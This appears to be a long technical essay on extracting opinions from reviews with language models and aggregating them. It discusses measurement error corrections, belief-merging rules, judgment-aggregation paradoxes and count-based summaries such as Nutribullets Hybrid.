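| Does the review judge this aspect? | 91.9% | 74.3% |
| If so, is the judgement positive, neutral or negative? | 82.3% | 79.4% |

GPT-4o was almost as good as a person at telling praise from criticism. It was much worse at identifying which aspects a review discussed. It got both the aspect and the polarity right for only 212 (42%) of the 509 opinions in the agreed labels. GPT-4o is an old model, and some aspects, such as "sacred atmosphere" and "spiritual authenticity", are hard to tell apart. The annotators still did far better with the same list, but they were two of the paper's authors and knew it well.

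*A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. Many of the errors came from misidentifying the aspect, and relatively few from misjudging the sentiment once the aspect was right. When either model labelled a review as discussing the "online" aspect, the label was correct only about 30% of the time.

Newer models have a related weakness. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, asked models whether a text was for, against or neutral towards a given target. GPT-5.6 was right on 78.5% of 3,006 English examples, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 74.8%. On 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 confused "for" with "against" only 35 times but made 620 errors involving "neutral". It had far more trouble deciding whether a stance existed than deciding its direction. The researchers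 turned off the models' reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts at once, so its scores probably understate what it can do.

A headline accuracy score can hide how often a model wrongly labels opinions as neutral. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection ?* (2025) calculated its headline score only on the stances for and against. A Llama model did well on that score, although it labelled many texts as neutral. In an extraction stage, any opinion wrongly labelled neutral is left out of the count.

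Some of these errors occur in texts that people also read differently. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had four graduate students label 40 statements from a deliberation as opposed, neutral or supportive, and all four agreed on only 15. The researchers then compared the model with each student by measuring how far each one's labels were from the consensus of the other three students. The model did at least as well as the student in 94% of comparisons. It was about as good as one careful reader, whose labels were not very reliable given how often the students disagreed.

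### How errors change the counts

Even fairly accurate extraction can reverse a majority. Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly favourable reviews that the model labels as favourable, and specificity, *c*, is the share of truly unfavourable reviews that it labels as unfavourable. If the true favourable share is *θ*, the measured share is

*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*).

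The first term counts the favourable reviews that the model recognised, and the second counts the unfavourable ones that it mistook for favourable. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the results are:

| True favourable share | Correctly counted | Wrongly counted as favourable | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40.5% | 11% | 51.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 19% | 23.5% |

In the first row, the model labels 84.5% of the reviews correctly, but a minority still appears to be a majority. In the second, a view held by one critic in twenty appears to be held by almost one in four, and about four-fifths of the favourable records are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that false positives dominate the error when a category is rare. Specificity is therefore especially important for minority views. With these rates,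 the measured share is too high when the true share is below two-thirds and too low when it is above.

Errors can also cancel out in a total. In Pant and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found 487 opinions and the annotators found 509, but only 267 of the model's opinions matched an annotator's on both review and aspect. The model missed 242 and added 220 that were not there, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the records are right.

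### Correcting the counts with a hand-labelled sample

Rearranging the equation gives *p* = (*s* + *c* − 1)*θ* + (1 − *c*), and solving for the true share gives

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels produced by language models. For the first row of the table, the correction gives (0.515 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.7 = 0.45, which is the true share.

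People have to estimate the two error rates by labelling a random sample. Suppose they label 200 reviews and find 90 favourable and 110 unfavourable. If the model labelled 81 of the 90 as favourable, its sensitivity is 81/90, or 90%. If it labelled 88 of the 110 as unfavourable, its specificity is 88/110, or 80%.

A sample of 200 leaves the corrected share quite uncertain. Even if the measured 51.5% came from enough reviews to make its own sampling error negligible, the 95% interval for the corrected share would run from about 38% to 52%. Favourable reviews are probably in the minority, but a narrow majority remains possible. For the 5% minority, the sample would include only about ten favourable reviews, and the interval would run from zero to about 13%.

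The police study had the same difficulty. The researchers reviewed 250 segments by hand and worked out how often each of the model's labels should have been a different label. They then relabelled all 3,850 segments at random according to those rates, and repeated this 10,000 times with resampled reviews. The estimated prevalence of every type of vulnerability fell, because the model had applied the labels too readily. The intervals stayed wide, particularly for the rarer types.

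Other methods measure the model's average error directly. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tests two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both compare expert labels with model labels on the same sample and use the difference to adjust the estimate for the full set. In the simplest version, if the model labels 51.5% of the sample favourable and experts label 45% favourable, researchers subtract 6.5 points from the model's figure for the full set.

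The subtraction needs a new sample for each set of documents. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, which are the same for both films, the model overstates the favourable share by 6.5 points for one film and 18.5 for the other. An adjustment from the first film would therefore be far too small for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for tests of AI models, noting that Rogan and Gladen's correction can reuse its calibration sample across models, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

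Human labels may be more useful alone than combined with a model's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right on economics than another's. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers added model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

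Baumann and colleagues tested for statistically significant differences, a stricter use of the labels than estimating a rough share for a summary. Still, given the result on human labels, someone who needs accurate counts for a film with 94 short reviews can simply label them all by hand. The corrections make more sense for a consultation with thousands of responses, or for a site that can reuse one hand-labelled sample across many similar films.

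### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *s* + *c* − 1, so it magnifies other errors when that number is small. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, each percentage point of error in the measured share becomes 1.4 points in the corrected one. In Pant and colleagues' test, GPT-4o detected opinions on an aspect with 52% sensitivity and 83% specificity. At those rates, each point of error would become 2.8.

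The correction also can't restore a rare opinion that the extraction model never detects, because the formula returns zero or a negative number when the measured share is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar detection failure, in which an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions flagged no defects in one test, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

A less visible failure occurs when error rates differ between groups of authors. Suppose that half the critics write plainly and half write with heavy irony, and that exactly half of each group liked the film. Sensitivity is 90% for both groups, but the model mistakes more of the ironic writers' complaints for praise:

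| | Plain writers | Ironic writers |
|---|---|---|
| True favourable share | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Measured share | 50% | 60% |
| Share after correcting with the average specificity of 80% | 43% | 57% |

The correction gives the right answer of 50% for all the critics together, but the wrong answer for each group, even though the plain writers' figure was right before the correction. A summary based on these numbers would report a 14-point difference between two groups that agree. A larger sample would not help unless the researchers also measured each group's error rates separately.

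Irony is only one possible cause. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that models may do worse on particular linguistic styles or demographic groups, and that the resulting bias can persist even when overall accuracy is high. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial to see how much this matters. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels, which were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one arm of the trial, gave 0.37 and 1.43.

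The hand-labelled sample must also cover every kind of document. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Its sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates also applied to those pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested. Anyone who used a summariser calibrated on professional critics' reviews for audience reviews would have to make the same assumption.

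### Checking the records

Two people should label the same documents independently, which is called double coding, before anyone judges the model. Pant and colleagues' annotators labelled aspects this way, without seeing GPT-4o's answers, which could have influenced theirs. If two people who know the definitions can't agree on whether a review discusses "sacred atmosphere", the definition needs revising, and a better model won't fix it.

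A second model is cheaper than a second person but a weaker check. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of the same 200 texts. The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79 and the people's at 0.77. Models that agree may share a misreading, so high agreement between them can't replace a sample rated by people.

The format also needs a category for anything that does not fit, with space for a short description. Pant and colleagues did not provide one for aspects, but they kept the labels that GPT-4o invented against its instructions. Eleven records had a polarity other than positive, neutral or negative, and ten of those were labelled "mixed", which suggests that the format lacked an option it needed. Someone has to read the entries in this category regularly. If twenty of them concern a film's music, that person should add music to the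 list and rerun the extraction on every review.

Finally, each record should link to the passage it came from. Pant and colleagues required a short quotation as evidence for every opinion, and a program then searched for the quotation in the review. The program could not find 14 of the 487 quotations, even after ignoring differences in case, punctuation and spacing. Those records should be checked first, although the model may only have paraphrased. A record can also be wrong even if its quotation is real, for example if the critic wrote "a triumph" sarcastically, so people need to read some of the matching passages too. They also need to read some complete documents, because an opinion that the model missed has no record to check.

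## Merging opinion records into one position

Once the records are complete, a stated rule has to combine them. The simplest rule counts the opinions on each aspect. Aghaebe and colleagues instead chose belief merging, a technique computer scientists developed to combine databases, sensor readings or expert opinions that contradict one another. For every position the group could take, it measures the distance to each source, then returns the closest position.

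### How distance-based merging works

The standard framework comes from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, who review it in *Logic Based Merging* (2011). Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, define its parts:

- A belief base is a consistent set of statements that one source accepts. A critic's might be "performances good, plot bad, pacing good". Two critics with identical views contribute two bases, so popularity can affect the result.
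- A possible world settles every question one way or the other. Three aspects that can each be good (1) or bad (0) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. In the world (1, 1, 0), the performances and plot are good and the pacing is bad.
- An integrity constraint excludes some worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, a city council can't build both a playground and a car park on one site, so the constraint excludes every world that contains both.
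- A distance measures how much a world disagrees with a source. The usual choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions on which the two differ.
- A combining function turns the distances from all the sources into a single number, most simply by adding them up.

For a world *w* and sources *K*₁ to *K*ₙ, the overall distance is

*D*(*w*) = *f*(*d*(*w*, *K*₁), …, *d*(*w*, *K*ₙ)),

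where *d* is the distance and *f* is the combining function. Merging returns the world with the smallest *D*(*w*) among those that satisfy the constraint, or all such worlds if several tie.

A source doesn't need to have a view on every aspect. If a critic doesn't mention the pacing, their belief base fits both worlds with good pacing and worlds with bad pacing. The distance from a candidate world to a belief base is the distance to the nearest world that fits the base, so an aspect the critic doesn't mention adds nothing to it.

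For the ten critics who split nine to one on the performances, six to four on the plot and five to five on the pacing, the summed Hamming distances are:

| World (performances, plot, pacing) | Critics who disagree on performances | On plot | On pacing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
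| (0, 1, 1) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |

With no constraint, the first two worlds tie. Both have good performances and a good plot, and they differ only on the pacing.

### What counts as a fair rule

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed nine conditions that a merging rule should meet, numbered IC0 to IC8:

| Condition | What it requires |
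|---|---|
| IC0, IC1 | The result obeys the constraint, and it is consistent as long as the constraint itself is. |
| IC2 | If the sources are compatible with one another and with the constraint, the result is everything they assert, together with the constraint. |
| IC3 | Only the meaning of the statements matters, not their wording. |
| IC4 | When two sources both obey the constraint, the rule does not favour either. The result is compatible with both or with neither. |
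| IC5, IC6 | If two groups, merged separately, have some acceptable worlds in common, merging them together returns exactly those worlds. |
| IC7, IC8 | If a stricter constraint leaves some of the winning worlds available, those worlds still win. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates IC5 to IC8 with neighbours choosing between a tennis court, a swimming pool and a car park. If one group would accept the court or the pool, and the other would accept the pool or the car park, IC5 and IC6 require the combined group to choose the pool. If the pool wins against both alternatives, IC7 and IC8 require that it still wins after the chairman removes the car park from the list.

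*Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) reports that adding up Hamming distances meets all nine conditions. These conditions are about treating sources equally and avoiding contradictions. None requires the result to show how many sources disagreed with it, so a rule can meet all nine and still hide a large minority's disagreement.

One of the conditions, IC4, is also open to dispute. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez, 2016) leaves it out, although Pino Pérez helped to formulate it. In the paper's example, Anne and Bob must choose one of four routes for a journey. Anne prefers the routes in order, from first to fourth. Bob likes the fourth best and the other three equally. The first route is a sensible compromise, since it is ideal for Anne and no worse for Bob than the second or third. But IC4 would forbid it because it is Anne's favourite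 and not Bob's.

### Aghaebe and colleagues' rule is a majority vote

Aghaebe and colleagues merge critics' opinions on seven aspects. Each aspect is either good or bad in a possible world, so there are 2⁷ = 128 worlds. Each critic *c* gives an aspect *j* a score *c*ⱼ between 0 and 1. The distance between a world and the critic on that aspect is 1 − *c*ⱼ if the aspect is good in that world and *c*ⱼ if it is bad. Adding these distances over the aspects gives the L1 (Manhattan) distance, which equals the Hamming distance when every score is 0 or 1. The merging rule skips missing scores and selects the world with the lowest total distance from all the critics. If several worlds tie, it averages them aspect by aspect. The general formula allows for an integrity constraint, but the procedure in the paper's appendix searches all 128 worlds without one.

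This procedure settles each aspect separately. The total distance for a world *w* is a sum over critics and, for each critic, over aspects. The order of addition makes no difference, so the total can also be written as

*D*(*w*) = *D*₁(*w*₁) + *D*₂(*w*₂) + … + *D*₇(*w*₇),

where *D*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ) is the critics' total disagreement with the world's verdict on aspect *j*. Each term depends on one verdict only. Without a constraint, every combination of verdicts is a permitted world, so choosing the cheaper verdict for each aspect gives the lowest total.

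Now suppose that *n* critics score an aspect and that their scores add up to *S*. Calling the aspect good costs

(1 − *c*ⱼ) summed over the *n* critics = *n* − *S*,

and calling it bad costs *S*. "Good" is therefore cheaper when *n* − *S* < *S*, which means that the average score *S*/*n* is above one half. If every score is 0 or 1, *S* is the number of favourable critics, and the rule returns "good" exactly when more than half of the critics who mention the aspect like it. That is a majority vote.

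If *S* is *n*/2, the two verdicts tie. The aspect is good in half of the tied worlds and bad in the other half, whatever the verdicts on the other aspects, so its average is 0.5. The merged value of an aspect can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Aghaebe and colleagues interpret this value as the probability that critics judge the aspect positively, but it can't be 0.6 or 0.9.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brams and colleagues with observing in 2007 that majority voting minimises the sum of Hamming distances. Aghaebe and colleagues say that merging balances conflicting evaluations "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting or arbitrary tie-breaking". Merging does avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, because an exact tie produces 0.5 instead of a random verdict, but at least for binary scores it otherwise gives the same result as majority voting.

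With scores between 0 and 1, strong opinions count for more than mild ones. If three critics give the plot 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is about 0.43 and the merged verdict is "bad", although two of the three lean towards "good". But the rule still handles each aspect separately and reduces the average to one of three values.

### What the merged values leave out

In the ten-critic example, the merged values are 1 for performances, 1 for plot and 0.5 for pacing. A nine-to-one split and a six-to-four split produce the same value. If all 94 reviews of a film mention the plot, a 48-to-46 split gives the same value as 94 to none. When an odd number of critics give an aspect binary scores, they cannot tie, so the merged value cannot be 0.5 however closely they are divided.

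The summaries did well in Aghaebe and colleagues' own evaluation, but a model that receives only these values lacks the information that four critics disliked the plot.

The merged values also don't show how easily each verdict could be overturned. The plot and the performances both have a value of 1, but if the extraction model misclassifies two favourable reviews of the plot as unfavourable, the six-to-four majority becomes a four-to-six minority and the plot's value falls to 0. Overturning the verdict on the performances would take five such mistakes.

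A value of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It can mean that the critics were evenly divided, that every critic gave the aspect a score of 0.5, or that nobody mentioned it. In the last case there are no scores to add up, so both verdicts total zero, the worlds tie, and the average is 0.5. This matters most for films with few reviews. A summary might say that the visuals divided critics when none of the ten reviews discussed them. Storing the number of critics who scored each aspect would prevent this mistake.

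Finally, the result depends only on the totals for each aspect, not on which opinions belong to the same critic. If each of the ten critics objects to exactly one aspect, and five of them object to the third, then five critics hold the view (1, 1, 0) and none holds (1, 1, 1). The two still tie, because the critics split evenly on the third aspect.

### Other ways to combine the distances

Adding up the distances is only one option. Another is to minimise the largest distance, so that the least satisfied source is as close to the result as possible. Suppose that nine critics approve of both the performances and the plot, and one rejects both:

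| World (performances, plot) | Distance from each of the nine | Distance from the one | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The sum selects (1, 1), so the merged position is approval of both aspects. The maximum produces a tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and averaging them gives 0.5 for each aspect. A summary would then call both aspects "mixed", even though nine of the ten critics liked both. The result would be the same with 900 approving critics and one dissenter, or if the tenth critic had loved the film and the extraction model had misread the review.

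Neither result describes these critics well, because the sum leaves out the dissenter and the maximum makes one critic look like half the group.

Minimising the maximum distance makes more sense when people have to live with the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to pay for neither. Minimising the total distance leads them to buy both, which leaves the third friend very unhappy. Minimising the maximum distance leads them to buy only one, so each friend gives way on one point. A summary of film reviews doesn't need this kind of compromise, because it can report that the critics disagree.

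The maximum also breaks IC6, one of the nine fairness conditions. Suppose one critic likes both the performances and the plot, and another dislikes both. Minimising the largest distance gives a tie between (1, 0), liking only the performances, and (0, 1), liking only the plot. A third critic mentions only the performances and likes them, which fits (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only (1, 0) is in both the tie and the third critic's set, so IC6 requires the rule to select only (1, 0) when all three critics are merged. But (0, 1) is also within one step of all three critics, so the tie remains and the third critic has no influence.

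A refinement called leximax fixes this. It lists each world's distances from largest to smallest and compares the lists entry by entry. The list for (1, 0) is 1, 1, 0 and the list for (0, 1) is 1, 1, 1, so leximax selects (1, 0). It meets all nine conditions, but it still gives a single dissenter great influence. In the example with nine approving critics, the list for (1, 1) starts with 2, while the lists for (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with 1, so leximax produces the same tie as the maximum.

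### Other measures of distance

The measure of distance can matter as much as the way of combining distances. The drastic distance is 0 if a world matches a source completely and 1 otherwise, so a near miss counts as much as total disagreement. If ten critics each object to exactly one thing, the rules compare the leading worlds as follows:

| World (performances, plot, pacing) | Critics with exactly this view | Sum of Hamming distances | Largest Hamming distance | Sum of drastic distances |
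|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

The first two worlds tie on the sum of Hamming distances. Minimising the largest distance selects universal praise because every critic is one objection away from it, although no critic holds that view. The sum of drastic distances selects the view that half of the critics hold in full. These results all come from the same thirty records, so choosing a rule means deciding what the summary should represent.

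The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the average-voter rule, which picks the submitted position with the smallest total Hamming distance to the others. Here it would select (1, 1, 0). This guarantees that at least one critic holds the merged view, though the result still doesn't show how many others do.

### What averaging does to tied worlds

Averaging tied worlds can erase differences between rules. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, one financial expert predicts that four shares will all rise and another predicts that all four will fall. An early rule by Liberatore and Schaerf returns two worlds, in which one expert or the other is completely right. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's arbitration approach returns the six worlds in which exactly two shares rise. Adding up Hamming distances returns all sixteen worlds, because each is a total distance of four from the two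 predictions. Each share rises in half the worlds under all three rules, so averaging gives the same result.

Under the first conclusion, the shares move together, and under the second, they can't all move together. But each set of worlds averages to 0.5 for every share, so anyone who receives only the averages can't tell which combinations the rule considered possible.

An alternative is to keep a probability for every complete world, meaning every combination of possible judgements. *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) does this for groups of language models that assess a research proposal's novelty, methodology and clarity, which gives eight worlds. Each model specialises in one aspect. A coordinating model repeatedly computes a shared target, and each specialist moves towards it, but only as far as its ability to distinguish between worlds allows.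 The method then measures any remaining gap. In a second example, a model with outdated knowledge can't distinguish recent confirmation that a technology works from recent evidence of harmful side effects, so a gap remains between its beliefs and the target.

Both examples are simulations in which Kostka and Chudziak chose the starting beliefs. The method is also designed to bring the models into agreement wherever possible. That is reasonable when the models are missing different pieces of information, but critics who disagree about a film's pacing have no error to correct.

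### When one judgement depends on others

Merging differs from majority voting when an integrity constraint connects the judgements. Suppose that three critics judge a film's plot and acting and say whether they recommend it. All three accept the rule that they should recommend a film if, and only if, its plot and acting are both good:

| | Plot | Acting | Recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
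| Critic 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most critics think the plot is good, most think the acting is good, and most don't recommend the film. These majority verdicts break the rule that a film with a good plot and good acting should be recommended, even though every critic follows it.

Legal scholars found this problem in courts and call it the doctrinal paradox. In Kornhauser and Sager's example, a defendant is liable if a contract prohibited an action and the defendant carried it out. Three judges with the same pattern of opinions as the critics find, by majority on each question, that the contract prohibited the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the two conditions and derives the verdict, but not if it votes on the verdict directly. The philosopher Philip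 Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever a group needs a common position on several connected questions.

For the film critics, an integrity constraint rules out any world that breaks the rule about recommendations. The summed Hamming distances for the majority's position and the four permitted worlds are:

| World (plot, acting, recommend) | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Total | Permitted? |
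|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

The majority's position is closest to the critics, but the constraint excludes it. The next three worlds tie at a distance of 4, and each is the exact view of one critic, so merging avoids the contradiction but does not produce a single answer.

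Averaging the three tied worlds gives 2/3 for the plot, 2/3 for the acting and 1/3 for the recommendation. These values make sense as probabilities if each tied world is equally likely, but rounding them to the nearest whole number gives (1, 1, 0), the position that the constraint excluded. This could easily happen in practice, because the prompt that Aghaebe and colleagues use to turn merged values into sentences defines only 1 and 0, so any fraction has to be rounded or left for the writing model to interpret. A pipeline with constraints should pass on the complete tied worlds or choose one by a stated rule.

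A different distance can also break the tie. Duddy and Piggins argue that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. The Hamming distance between critics 1 and 3 is 2, even though their disagreement about the recommendation follows from their disagreement about the plot. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other, which is 1 here. With their measure, the totals for the permitted worlds are 2 for (1, 1, 1), 3 for (1, 0, 0), 3 for (0, 1, 0) and 4 for (0, 0, 0). The first total is the smallest, so the merged position is to recommend the film, although two of the three critics don't.

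### What logic adds to counting

Belief merging can also draw conclusions that no source stated. In the encyclopedia's example of four medical experts, two say that vaccines A and B are effective in people over 65. The third says that D is effective and A is not. The fourth says that A is effective, and that C is effective if B is. Minimising the sum of Hamming distances selects the world in which all four vaccines are effective, because it contradicts only the third expert, and only about A.

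The conclusion that C works combines the first two experts' opinion of B with the fourth expert's conditional statement. None of the experts said outright that C works, so counting direct statements would miss this conclusion. The inference is useful if the experts are reliable, but it would be misleading to write that the experts consider C effective.

Aghaebe and colleagues' pipeline can't make inferences like this, because its records have no field for conditional statements and it applies no constraints between aspects. Such constraints would also be hard to justify for film reviews. A critic can admire the script, visuals and performances and still think the film fails, or enjoy a film with an absurd plot. Any combination of verdicts on the seven aspects is possible, so majority voting can't produce a logical contradiction.

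In that setting, belief merging has no practical advantage over counting, because a program can calculate seven averages and compare each with one half without checking the 128 worlds. Merging would be more useful for a grant committee whose members must follow a written rule linking their scores to their recommendation.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the discursive dilemma is not confined to a few unlucky cases. They also proved the first impossibility theorem about combining connected judgements, which limits the voting rules that could always avoid the dilemma. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved two more impossibility theorems and derived from the second a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more options.

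One version of the result uses four conditions:

- The rule accepts any set of individual judgements, provided that each person's judgements are complete and consistent.
- The group's judgements are always complete and consistent too.
- The group's judgement on each question depends only on the individual judgements about that question. This condition is called independence.
- If everyone gives the same answer to a question, so does the group.

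When the questions are connected richly enough, as in the court case, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's views.

Majority voting on each question meets the first, third and fourth conditions but fails the second, as the example of the three critics shows. Constrained merging violates independence. If Critics 2 and 3 had instead disliked both the plot and the acting, the votes on whether to recommend the film would still be one to two, but merging would select only (0, 0, 0), which rejects it. With the original judgements, the film was recommended in one of the tied worlds. The group's recommendation therefore depends on what the critics think about the plot and acting, as it arguably should when one judgement is supposed to follow from the others.

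The theorems allow some reasonable methods. A group can vote on the plot and acting and derive the recommendation from the results. It can also leave some questions unanswered, but this helps less than it might seem, because rules that keep independence and respect unanimity then give the decision to a fixed subset of the members. The theorems also don't prevent majority voting on unconnected questions. If every combination of verdicts is consistent, as with the seven film aspects, majority voting meets the conditions, except that it can't settle exact ties.

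Giving up independence makes a rule easier to manipulate. Everaere and colleagues give an example in which three friends plan a holiday. Each friend's base is the set of plans they would accept:

| Plan | Marie | Alain | Pierre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home, short holiday | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mountains, short holiday | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seaside, long holiday | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seaside and mountains, long holiday | Yes | No | No |

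The first three plans tie, each with a total Hamming distance of 1, so the group might choose the long seaside holiday, which Marie doesn't want. But if she hides that she would accept a long holiday with both the seaside and the mountains, the long seaside holiday is further from the nearest plan she admits to accepting, and its total rises to 2. Only the first two plans remain tied, and Marie likes both.

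If scores are binary, a critic can't gain by misreporting an opinion under Aghaebe and colleagues' rule. Misreporting an opinion of the plot can only push the verdict on the plot away from the critic's real view, and it doesn't affect the verdicts on other aspects. If scores can fall between 0 and 1, a critic who mildly likes the plot can exaggerate and score it 1 instead of 0.6, which makes a favourable verdict more likely. Film critics have little reason to exaggerate, but participants in a public consultation might if they knew that stronger language carried more weight.

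Merging also has its own impossibility theorem. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez consider sources that rank possible worlds from most to least plausible, instead of only accepting some and rejecting the rest. They prove that a merging rule must be dictatorial if it meets their versions of two of Arrow's conditions. The rule must handle a sufficiently wide range of rankings, and its choice between some worlds can't depend on how the sources rank the others, which is a form of independence. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary belief bases, which only separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones and so can't rank three worlds. It would become relevant if each record ranked several overall verdicts on a film.

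All these theorems concern rules that must turn many views into one position. They don't apply to a report that two of the three critics liked the plot, two liked the acting and one recommends the film. Those counts are consistent because they don't attribute a shared view of the film as a whole to the critics.

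## Aggregating so that the spread of opinion survives

The simplest rule that keeps a disagreement visible is to list, for each aspect, how many sources are in favour, how many are against and how many don't mention it. Belief merging reduced the ten critics' views to "good, good, tied", whereas a counting rule keeps the splits of nine to one, six to four and five to five. The writing model can then include those figures in the summary.

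### Counts and thresholds

The number of sources that don't mention an aspect matters because a majority of the critics who discuss it can be a small share of all the critics. In the film example, only 30 of 94 reviews mentioned the pacing. If the aggregate includes the number that didn't, the model can write that 18 of the 30 critics who discuss the pacing dislike it and that the other 64 don't mention it.

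A long list of counts is tiring to read, so a system may add labels such as "agreed" and "contested". Someone then has to choose the cut-off, and the ten critics show how much depends on it:

| Aspect (for–against) | "Agreed" means over half | "Agreed" means at least two-thirds | "Agreed" means everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performances (9–1) | Agreed | Agreed | Contested |
| Plot (6–4) | Agreed | Contested | Contested |
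| Pacing (5–5) | Contested | Contested | Contested |

A summary using the lowest cut-off would mention only a dispute about the pacing. The highest cut-off makes the performances look as contested as the pacing because of a single dissenter.

Minority views need a cut-off too. With a cut-off of 10% of critics, the summary mentions the one who disliked the performances, but at 20% it doesn't. A 5% cut-off excludes nobody in a set of ten, but in a consultation with 10,000 responses it could exclude a view that 499 people hold. A fixed minimum of five people would exclude the four critics who disliked the plot, yet it might include hundreds of separate views in the consultation.

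Counts for separate aspects still don't show which opinions the same critic holds. A program can also count whole positions, meaning each critic's combination of opinions across all the aspects, so readers can see whether any of the ten critics liked everything. This works for three aspects, but if critics can praise, criticise or ignore each of seven aspects, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible positions, and most critics would probably hold one that no other critic holds.

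Labels do little harm if the counts accompany them, but replacing the counts with a label loses information. An influential design from before the current generation of language models did this.

### Nutribullets Hybrid and its four labels

Shah and colleagues built Nutribullets Hybrid to summarise research on food and health. They used 6,640 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and short summaries of those studies from the health website Healthline. A typical summary was about 25 words long and drew on three studies.

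The system first turns the abstracts into a database. One trained model finds the foods, nutrients and health conditions, and another classifies the relation between them, for example as "increases", "decreases", "controls" or "unclear/insignificant". A third model selects the rows to include in the summary. Its training rewarded rows that resembled the content of the human summary and differed from one another, with a small penalty for each extra row.

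Fixed rules then compare the selected rows with the rest of the database and assign one of four labels:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under-reported | The number of studies is below a threshold |
| Population scoping | Coverage of a specific population is below a threshold |
| Contradiction | Two studies give different relations for the same food and condition |
| Agreement | None of the above |

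A text-infilling model writes the summary by filling gaps in a partly written text. The system gives it a randomly chosen human-written summary with the same label, such as one about kale that describes the evidence in humans as mixed. The selected foods and conditions follow this example, with blanks for the relations between them. The model fills the blanks following the example's pattern, so the label shapes the whole summary.

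One conflicting pair is enough to trigger the label "contradiction", however many studies agree. If nineteen studies found that a food lowers a risk and one found no clear effect, they would get the same label as a ten-to-ten split. The rule also compares only the names of the relations, so one study labelled "decreases" and another labelled "controls" would count as a contradiction even if both found that the food helps.

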